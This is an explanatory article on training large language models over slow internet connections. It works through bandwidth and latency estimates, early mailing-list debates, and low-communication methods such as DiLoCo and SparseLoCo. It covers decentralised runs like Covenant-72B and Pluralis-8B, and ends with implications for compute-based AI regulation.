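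Whether training would take longer than a human life depends on the size of the network. With a fixed batch size and the rule of 20 tokens per weight, a bigger network needs both more steps and longer exchanges, so the total exchange time grows with the square of the number of weights. With batches of 4 million tokens and 32-bit numbers sent at 60 megabits a second, the exchanges would take about three weeks for a network of 600 million weights, 8 years for 7 billion, and 830 years for 70 billion. They would take 80 years at about 22 billion weights. DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens needs far fewer steps, which would raise that threshold to about 86 billion. Naive training would therefore take longer than a human life only for large networks, although 8 years is already too long for anyone who wants a useful model of 7 billion weights.

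Experiments confirm that low bandwidth alone can slow training. *SPICE* (2026) reduced bandwidth from 10 gigabits a second to 1 without adding delay. It reports that the methods that exchange every weight all slowed down, while its own method, which sends only some of them, kept nearly the same speed.

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested a different way of dividing the work, in which several GPUs share each long passage of text. A network of 800 million weights trained more than 20 times slower at 300 megabits a second than at 100 gigabits. Finishing its 16 billion tokens on the slower links would have taken an estimated 150 days or more, so the researchers measured only its speed. Since bandwidth was about 330 times lower, the formula implies that communication took up roughly 6% of the time on the fast links, so a run that spends little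 of its time communicating in a data centre can still slow down badly over slow connections.

### Bandwidth and delay

Latency matters much less than bandwidth in these examples. A delay of 0.1 seconds at each of DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 steps would add about six and a half hours to the run. Latency can matter more when each step requires many messages in sequence. In a ring of 1,000 home computers, a piece of the gradient makes almost 2,000 hops per step, and at 0.05 seconds a hop the delays would add about nine months. A group that size would do better to send its results through a few well-connected servers.

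Model parallelism needs more messages sent one after another. Suppose each of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers sat on a different distant machine. The data would make 61 hops on the forward pass and 61 on the backward pass. At 0.05 seconds a hop, this would add about 6 seconds to each step and a little over two weeks to the whole run. If engineers also split the matrices inside each layer between distant machines, and each layer needed four exchanges per step, the total delay would be about a month.

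Dividing the network this way still leaves a bandwidth problem, because the machines now have to send the results for every token. If each token's result is 7,000 two-byte numbers, a batch of 63 million tokens comes to 7 trillion bits on the forward pass and as much again on the backward pass. At 60 megabits a second, a machine in the middle of the network would spend 2.7 days sending the results for each batch, and the whole run would take about 1,750 years. Wider layers would help, as they do between chips in a data centre, because widening a layer increases the arithmetic faster than the traffic.

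Developers can buy more bandwidth, but they can't make signals travel much faster. Epoch AI estimated the effect on a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run that would train a network of 72 trillion weights, more than 100 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 has, at 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. With 16-bit numbers and links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second, each exchange of gradients would take about 220 milliseconds, including 24 milliseconds of signal delay. The calculation assumes a ring that sends data in both directions at once, so each link carries about one gradient each way. Epoch AI put the cost of the network at about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. A large company could afford such links, though a volunteer could not. This is a planning estimate for a network nobody has built, and the links would have 30 times the bandwidth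 of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. It does show that distance by itself doesn't make training slow.

### Early versions of the objection

People raised this objection decades before anyone trained a large language model. In May 1999, Michael Lorrey suggested on a mailing list that volunteers' computers could share the processing for a test AI, as they already did for SETI@home's search for signals from space. Billy Brown (1999), in *RE: seti@home stats*, replied that this might work for small tests during development, but that internet delays were "just too long" for running an AI. By the calculations above, delay is the smaller problem for today's usual training methods, but in 1999 nobody knew what methods an AI would use.

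Two years later, James Rogers (2001) made a more general case in *AI over the Internet*, posted to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology. He was answering a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, that the internet already had enough computing power for an intelligence greater than a human's. Rogers argued that slow links with long delays were unsuitable for practically any plausible AI, and that spreading the work over the internet would reduce performance for most problems. The next day he guessed that a task a basement cluster could finish in a day might take years over the internet. He was right about naive data parallelism, and if anything he underestimated the slowdown. Training DeepSeek-V3 that way at home connection speeds would take 5,300 years, about 35,000 times as long as its real run.

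Rogers later based his argument on Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing. If a share s of a job cannot be divided, M machines speed it up by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ M).

If 1% of the job cannot be divided, 1,000 machines are only 91 times as fast as one, and no number of machines can be more than 100 times as fast. Exchanging gradients limits training in much the same way, because adding machines does not shorten the exchange. Rogers also claimed that the pieces of data in any AI would have to depend strongly on each other, and that no redesign could remove this dependence.

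Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: AI over the Internet*, disputed that claim and proposed splitting off many independent packages of work that would "rendezvous" a second, a minute or an hour later. He thought Rogers had shown that parts of a distributed mind would be cut off from one another for millions of clock ticks or more, but not how much intelligence would be lost as a result. Yudkowsky accepted that some thinking would not suit the internet, such as work where nobody can predict which operations will need each other's results immediately. Another participant (2001) thought it was too early to say, because few known problems suited the internet but nobody knew whether an AI could be designed to suit it.

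Neither man had experimental evidence. Rogers correctly described what happens when machines have to synchronize at every step. Yudkowsky's packages resemble later methods in which machines train separately and occasionally combine their results, but he gave no method for training a network this way and no reason to expect the separate parts to stay compatible.

By 2020 the objection concerned neural networks specifically. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group trying to build an open rival to GPT-3, considered pooling people's GPUs and decided against it. Its *FAQ* from that October describes backpropagation as too "dense and sensitive" for the methods then available, and adds that mixtures of experts performed much worse than ordinary models. That comparison now looks out of date, since DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. EleutherAI also doubted that enough people would contribute, and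 warned that existing methods could not keep out attackers. Faster connections would not solve either of those problems.

Alexander Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, argued against the objection that internet connections are too slow for distributed training. Long is one of the developers of Agora and has an interest in the answer. He compared internet links of about 200 megabits a second with data centre links of about 500 gigabits a second, which are 2,500 times faster, and agreed that ordinary distributed training is far slower over the internet. But he disputed the assumption that developers would use ordinary methods unchanged.

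### The assumptions behind the 5,000 years

The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 depends on several choices that developers could make differently. The table shows how long communication would take at 60 megabits a second if they changed only one of them. These times are lower bounds because they assume that the network would still learn as much from each step.

| Assumption | Alternative | Time for communication |
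|---|---|---|
| The machines exchange results at every step | Once every 100 steps | 53 years |
| Each number has 32 bits | 8 bits | 1,300 years |
| Every weight's change is sent | One weight in ten | 530 to 1,200 years |
| Each machine has a home connection | 1 gigabit a second | 320 years |
| Each machine holds the whole network | One layer per machine, 100 machines per layer | about 105 years |

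Sending numbers for only one weight in ten may not cut traffic tenfold, because each machine may also have to send each weight's position. A position among 671 billion weights takes 40 bits, more than the number itself.

The last row combines data and model parallelism. Each layer has 100 machines, and each machine handles a hundredth of the batch, so sending the tokens' results takes about 18 years instead of 1,750. Machines that hold the same layer also have to exchange gradients for its roughly 11 billion weights, which takes another 87 years. Most volunteers couldn't hold a whole copy of the model anyway, since DeepSeek-V3 needs the memory of about nine H100s.

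The savings multiply, so eight-bit numbers and an exchange every 100 steps would together cut 5,300 years to 13, and a gigabit connection would then cut that to about ten months. Experiments are needed to show whether a network still learns well under these conditions. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* sorts the main methods into sparse, asynchronous and infrequent updates, and *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a model of 72 billion weights over the internet by sending heavily compressed updates infrequently.

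The number of steps is harder to reduce. Epoch AI assumes that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the training data. Under that rule, its estimate for a much larger run implies a critical size of about 95 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's actual batches reached 63 million tokens, so larger ones could not have saved many steps without wasting computation. The steps also have to run in sequence, and signals cannot travel faster than light, but in this example those limits cause delays of weeks or months, far less than 5,000 years.

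The formula is also optimistic in assuming that all the machines are equally fast and none of them leaves. If 999 machines had gigabit links and one had a 60-megabit link, the ordinary method would make everyone wait 8 days for each exchange. Failures are common even in data centres. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Their own 40-day run with volunteers had 607 departures, about one every 95 minutes. With standard software, a departure during an exchange stops the whole job, which restarts from its last saved state. If each exchange took 8 days and a machine left every 95 minutes, the group would never complete a step.

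Some researchers want to use slow links to enforce limits on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers capping the bandwidth between groups of chips so that communication takes more than 99% of the time in a large training run, which would make the run at least 100 times slower. Like the 5,000-year estimate, this figure depends on the groups exchanging results after every step. If each group trained for 100 steps between exchanges, which the report also considers, communication would take about as long as computing, and the run would be only about twice as slow as without the cap.

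## How far training over slow connections has got

Researchers have found ways for machines using data parallelism to exchange results less often and send less each time. They can also split a network between distant machines and compress the signals that pass between its parts. Since 2024, teams have used these methods to train language models of up to 72 billion weights over the internet, but the largest such run used only about a thousandth as much computing as training Grok 4 did.

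### Many steps between exchanges

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which built on older methods for averaging networks that had trained separately. Several copies of the network, called replicas, start with the same weights. A replica may run on one machine or on a group of machines with fast links between them. Each replica trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps without communicating with the others, then calculates how much each weight has changed. The replicas average these changes and apply the average to the old shared weights, so they all start the next round with the same weights.

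The update also includes momentum, a running total of past movements. If θ is a shared weight, Δ is the average movement and m is the running total, then

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ + α(Δ + βm),

where β is usually 0.9 and α sets the size of the change. Suppose a weight stands at 0.50 and three replicas move it by +0.03, +0.01 and +0.05, an average of +0.03. If the old running total is 0.02, the new one is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.048. With α = 0.6, the weight moves by 0.6 × (0.03 + 0.9 × 0.048), or about 0.044, to 0.544. Momentum therefore pushes a weight further when successive rounds agree on the direction.

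In DiLoCo, the replicas have different weights after the first local step, so each calculates its gradient for a slightly different network, and the result differs from that of training on one big machine. Only experiments can show how much this matters. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues trained networks of 35 million to 10 billion weights with 30 local steps per exchange. With eight replicas, the final loss was 3.9% higher than under ordinary training for the smallest network, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion weights. At 10 billion weights, two replicas did very slightly better than ordinary training and four did 0.29% worse, while total communication fell more than a hundredfold.

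Exchanging updates less often does not reduce the required bandwidth enough for home connections. Charles and colleagues simulated a network the size of DeepSeek-V3 and calculated the bandwidth that would keep the chips busy half the time. Ordinary training needed 324 gigabits a second. DiLoCo needed 4.3 with 100 local steps between exchanges and 1.7 with 300. Even the lower figure is still about 28 times a typical home upload speed.

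### Sending only the largest changes

DiLoCo still sends a number for every weight at each exchange. Many of these numbers are close to zero, so a machine could send only the largest ones. But when Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) simply added this rule to DiLoCo in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, the loss rose steeply. They suspect that the momentum keeps repeating the few large changes until they outweigh the rest.

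Their own method, SparseLoCo, drops the shared momentum and gives each replica a private memory, e, of the changes it has not yet sent. At each exchange, a replica whose weights have moved by Δ does the following:

e ← βe + Δ

s = Q(Top-k(e))

e ← e − s

θ ← θ + α × (average of s over all replicas).

Top-k keeps the k largest entries and drops the others. Q rounds the kept entries to very low precision, and s is the message the replica sends. The table shows two rounds for four weights, sending one entry per round with β = 0.95 and no rounding.

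| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement in round 1 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Sent | 0.04 | | | |
| Saved for later | 0 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Movement in round 2 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 95% of the saved amount plus the new movement | 0.01 | −0.0195 | 0.039 | 0.0485 |
| Sent | | | | 0.0485 |

Weight 4 changed too little in round 1 to be sent, but most of that change is sent in round 2 along with the new change. Small changes that keep going in the same direction eventually add up to one large enough to send.

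SparseLoCo cuts each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 weights. In the version that trained Covenant-72B, each replica sent the 64 largest entries of every block, using two bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That makes 64 × 14 = 896 bits per block, while sending the whole block at 32 bits per weight would take 131,072, or 146 times as many. Positions make up most of the message, so compressing the values further would save little.

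Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods by training a network of 512 million weights with eight replicas on 10 billion tokens. Each total below is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Message size | Exchanges | Total | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2.5 TB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 local steps | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
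| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of the weights | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of the weights | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training while sending about 900 times less data. When the replicas sent a random 3.12% of the weights instead of the largest, the loss rose to 2.98. Two bits per value worked as well as 32, but one bit ruined training, with a loss of 4.79.

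Sarfi and colleagues think the private memory serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum, because both accumulate past movements. To test this, they gave each DiLoCo replica its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of the momentum's entries after every exchange. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for standard DiLoCo and 2.868 without momentum.

### Splitting the network between machines

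In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every replica has to hold the whole network. At two bytes per weight, a network of 72 billion weights takes up about 145 gigabytes, more than any home GPU can store. Training a network this large on home GPUs therefore requires model parallelism, in which each machine holds one part, or stage, of the network.

Avraham and colleagues compress the signals between stages about a hundredfold by confining them to a small subspace. A point in a room has three coordinates, but if it is known to lie on a particular straight line, one number is enough to locate it. Similarly, if the design allows a signal of 4,096 numbers to vary in only about 40 directions, about 40 numbers describe it exactly. This compression loses no information, but the network has to learn to work with less freedom in what it can pass from one stage to the next.

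Machines that hold the same stage must also keep their weights in agreement. Avraham and colleagues have them average a small fraction of their weights at a time while training continues. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes another option, applying SparseLoCo's equations to each stage separately.

### The 5,000-year example again

With 30 local steps between exchanges, the DeepSeek-V3 example would need about 7,800 exchanges instead of 235,000. Compressing the messages 146-fold would cut the time per exchange from 8.3 days to about 82 minutes. Together, these changes would reduce the total communication time over home connections from 5,300 years to about 1.2 years.

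This count assumes that the replicas still pass running totals around a ring. That works poorly with SparseLoCo because each replica picks different weights to send, so a running total gains entries as it goes round. In Covenant-72B, each replica instead uploaded its own update once and downloaded the others'. For DeepSeek-V3, the upload would be about 18 gigabytes, or 41 minutes at 60 megabits a second, however many replicas took part. The download would grow with the number of replicas, as the table shows for a link that receives 500 megabits a second.

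| Replicas | Download per exchange | Time per exchange | Time for all exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 TB | 93 minutes | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 1.8 TB | 8 hours | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 18 TB | 3.4 days | 73 years |

A central server could add up the updates before sending them out, but the sum would cover many more weights than any single update. The times also leave out the arithmetic.

Splitting the network would help further. Suppose each machine held one layer and each layer had 100 machines. Compressing the signals a hundredfold and applying SparseLoCo's savings to the weights would then cut the communication time from about 105 years to about ten weeks, by the same calculation. However, a single layer of DeepSeek-V3 is too big for most home GPUs to train.

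Nobody knows whether a network the size of DeepSeek-V3 would learn as well with these methods as it does with ordinary training. The largest network fully trained with SparseLoCo had 72 billion weights, about a ninth as many. DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture of experts, and Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo on only one such network, which had 645 million weights. SparseLoCo did almost exactly as well on that network as ordinary training.

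### Covenant-72B

Before 2026, the best-known attempt was INTELLECT-1, a network of 10 billion weights that the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024 using DiLoCo. Up to 14 groups of eight H100s trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging 8-bit updates.

Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026, is seven times larger. Participants, called peers, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens with SparseLoCo. Each peer had at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and held a full replica of the model. Anyone with such hardware could join without permission, and at least 70 peers did. The system accepted updates from at most 20 peers at a time, and from 16.9 on average.

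Training that anyone can join needs a defence against cheating. *Covenant-72B* describes a validator program that decides which peers' updates to include by measuring how much each update lowers the loss on small samples of data. It tests each update on data assigned to that peer and on other data. A peer whose update helps more on the other data gets a negative score, because it probably copied someone else's work. The system also rescales every update so that no peer can dominate the average, and pays peers through a blockchain.

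In each round, the peers trained for 20 minutes and exchanged updates in an average of 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

The reported link speeds are too low to account for the 70 seconds. *Covenant-72B* gives limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, uploading one compressed update of about 2 gigabytes would take 145 seconds, and downloading the other 19 would take about ten minutes. A tighter encoding of the positions could save at most about a third. Sarfi and colleagues describe the same speeds as measurements on a test node. Neither paper explains the mismatch.

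A likely explanation is that someone wrote megabits instead of megabytes. At 110 megabytes a second the upload takes 18 seconds, and at 500 the downloads take 76, close to the reported time. In a smaller test, 15 peers exchanged updates for a model with 8 billion weights in 12 seconds, which also fits megabytes much better. If the speeds were in megabytes, the peers had links of several gigabits a second, which data centres have but most homes don't. If they were in megabits, the peers would have spent only 60 to 70% of their time computing.

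The finished network performs about as well as older networks of its size trained in data centres. On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens and released in 2023. It did worse on other tests, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense, on which it scored 80.6% compared with LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%.

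The MMLU result also depends on a short final phase of 14 billion tokens, which included instructions, code and mathematics. Before that phase the network scored 62.5%. The networks differ in their data as well as their training method, so the comparison does not show how much training over the internet lowered quality. Measuring that would have required training the same network on the same data in a data centre, which Sarfi and colleagues say was too expensive.

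### Home GPUs, and Google's data centres

Pluralis-8B, from July 2026, comes closest to the idea of many small machines training one network. Avraham and colleagues split a network of 8.6 billion weights into seven stages and trained it on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. They used 330 outside machines, most with consumer GPUs, plus a few that Pluralis ran. A machine needed a connection of about 200 megabits a second and a round-trip delay of no more than about 80 milliseconds.

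Each worker machine holds one stage of the network and does the arithmetic for it. Separate trainer programs, which need no GPU, send each batch through one worker per stage, giving priority to the fastest route. If a worker disappears, the trainer uses another with the same stage, so the run continues. In tests on networks of about a billion weights, training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the workers took part in the averaging. Avraham and colleagues report that the loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre.

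The run processed about 170,000 tokens a second, with 63% of the efficiency of a baseline on H100s in a data centre. Avraham and colleagues report 4.2 tokens per trillion FLOP of pooled capacity, which implies a combined peak speed of about 40 quadrillion FLOP a second, equal to about 41 H100s. At 63% efficiency, the hundreds of volunteers' machines did the work of about 26 H100s in a data centre over the 40 days.

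Google DeepMind has developed the same methods for joining its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a network of 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Each site continues training when another fails, and sites can use different generations of TPU. Networks trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

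Google also reported two results from simulations. Joining eight data centres needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198, and when hardware failed often, 88% of computing time was useful instead of 27%. The experiment is good evidence that a company can train one network at several distant sites without building special links, but it does not show that strangers with unreliable machines could do so.

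### Orion-100B

Macrocosmos, a company that trains networks by splitting them between machines, claimed a larger network in 2026. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a network of 100 billion weights split into 16 stages, with three machines for each stage. The 48 machines each had one A100 GPU and were spread over five American data centres. Compression made the signals between stages 64 times smaller, reducing them from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Cruz says training ran at about 65% of the speed the same chips would reach with fast links.

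The run lasted about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens. A network of this size needs 2 trillion by the rule of 20 tokens per weight, so Macrocosmos completed about 0.05% of a full training run. At the reported 9,000 tokens a second, a full run on the same 48 machines would take seven years. Orion-100B shows that the machines can keep each other supplied with work, but not that the trained network would be good.

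Cruz expects that exchanging weights every 100 steps instead of every ten would raise the share of time spent on training from 82% to 98% without harming the network. But Sarfi and colleagues found that with eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.76 at 15 local steps to 2.87 at 100. The increase would probably be smaller with three replicas, though it is unlikely to be zero.

### Training by trial and error

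In the later stages of training, a network often attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. This suits slow connections, because a machine that only generates attempts downloads the weights and sends back text rather than gradients. It can usually work with weights that are a few steps old. Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped to further train an existing model with 32 billion weights. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights.

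Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They add that the cause may be this kind of training in general, rather than spreading it over the internet.

### Quality falls as machines join

Each new replica makes the quality problem worse. The table shows the final loss Sarfi and colleagues reported for a network of 512 million weights with 50 local steps per exchange. The SparseLoCo row uses whichever message size worked best.

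| Method | 8 replicas | 16 replicas | 32 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |

Charles and colleagues found that, under ordinary training, the loss is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.095. By that formula, a network with about half as many weights would reach a loss of 2.88 instead of 2.69 under ordinary training. Since a network half the size also trains on half as many tokens, it needs about a quarter of the computing, so about three-quarters has in effect been wasted. This conversion is rough because the two studies used different text.

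Epoch AI is more optimistic. It estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one replica to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If quality kept falling at the same rate with each doubling, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to reach the same quality. But nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 replicas. Quality fell faster in SparseLoCo's tests than the estimate implies, although those networks were small, and Charles and colleagues found that larger networks lose less quality.

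*MuLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, replaces the optimiser for each replica's local steps with Muon, whose updates vary less between replicas. With many replicas, the method worked better than DiLoCo, and it remained competitive with ordinary training at 15 billion weights.

*SPICE* has each replica send a few of its weights to a small group of others, and the groups change every round. Replicas send the weights' values rather than changes to them, because the replicas never become identical and a receiver would apply a change to a different starting point. With 16 replicas, each sends about 15 times fewer numbers than in ordinary training, and the amount it downloads no longer has to grow with the total number of replicas. The evidence so far comes from 32 replicas of a network with only 134 million weights.

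### Finding enough computers

The table puts the runs beside Grok 4, using the rule of six FLOP per weight per token for all but Grok 4.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |
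| Grok 4, in a data centre | not published | not published | 5 × 10²⁶ (estimate) |

Epoch AI argues that bandwidth is not the main reason for this gap and points out that nobody has yet combined all the available methods. If the INTELLECT-1 team had rounded its updates to four bits and sent a quarter of them, it could have trained a network eight times larger over the same links. A larger network also trains on more tokens, so the run would have used 64 times as many FLOP. Covenant AI has since used a similar approach.

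Gathering enough chips is the harder problem. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network, Covenant AI's, had a working speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. Covenant AI's own figures imply a much lower speed. Each peer processed about 12 million tokens per round, which takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, in a little over 21 minutes, so twenty peers together did about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Epoch AI may have counted the chips' maximum speed instead of their actual speed.

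At Covenant-72B's actual speed, a training run of Grok 4's size would take about 200 years. Instant connections between peers would cut that by only about 6%. To finish in 100 days, the project would need about 14,000 peers, or about 114,000 B200 GPUs. Renting them for that long would cost about $1.7 billion, based on Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour per peer.

But bandwidth would become a problem again with that many peers. If each had to download an update from every other, one exchange would take more than five days at 500 megabits a second, even for a network of only 72 billion weights. Quality would probably fall too. A group could avoid both problems by using fewer, larger peers, each a small data centre, but then most people couldn't take part. Epoch AI is right that a lack of chips holds back today's projects, but its argument that bandwidth will not limit much larger ones depends on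 methods such as *SPICE* working at a far greater scale than anyone has tried.

Decentralised training runs have grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs have grown about five times a year. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. If frontier runs stopped growing, decentralised runs would close a 1,000-fold gap in a little over two years. But growing quickly from a tiny base is easy, and the projects will eventually run out of chip owners willing to take part.

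Epoch AI uses two older projects to estimate where that limit might be. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second at its peak. At that speed, 100 days of computing would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's training run, although Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is very different from training a model. The machines behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, enough to build a data centre that could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin pays its participants, however, and a training network would need a comparable way to reward its own. From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it doubts that they will catch up with the frontier this decade.

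With these methods, governments can be less sure that every important training run happens in one large, visible data centre. Laws such as the EU's AI Act use training compute as a rough sign of which models need oversight. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could hide a large run by splitting it between several cloud companies. Sites that exchange data only every 38 minutes, as INTELLECT-1's did, are harder to spot from their traffic, and a volunteer network with no central coordinator may have no single place where an authority could shut it down. But the methods do not reduce the number of chips that a powerful model needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful. The models most likely to fall outside rules aimed at data centres are therefore those that volunteer networks can train. In 2026 such networks could manage training runs of about 5 × 10²³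 FLOP, and one as large as Folding@home could manage runs about forty times larger.
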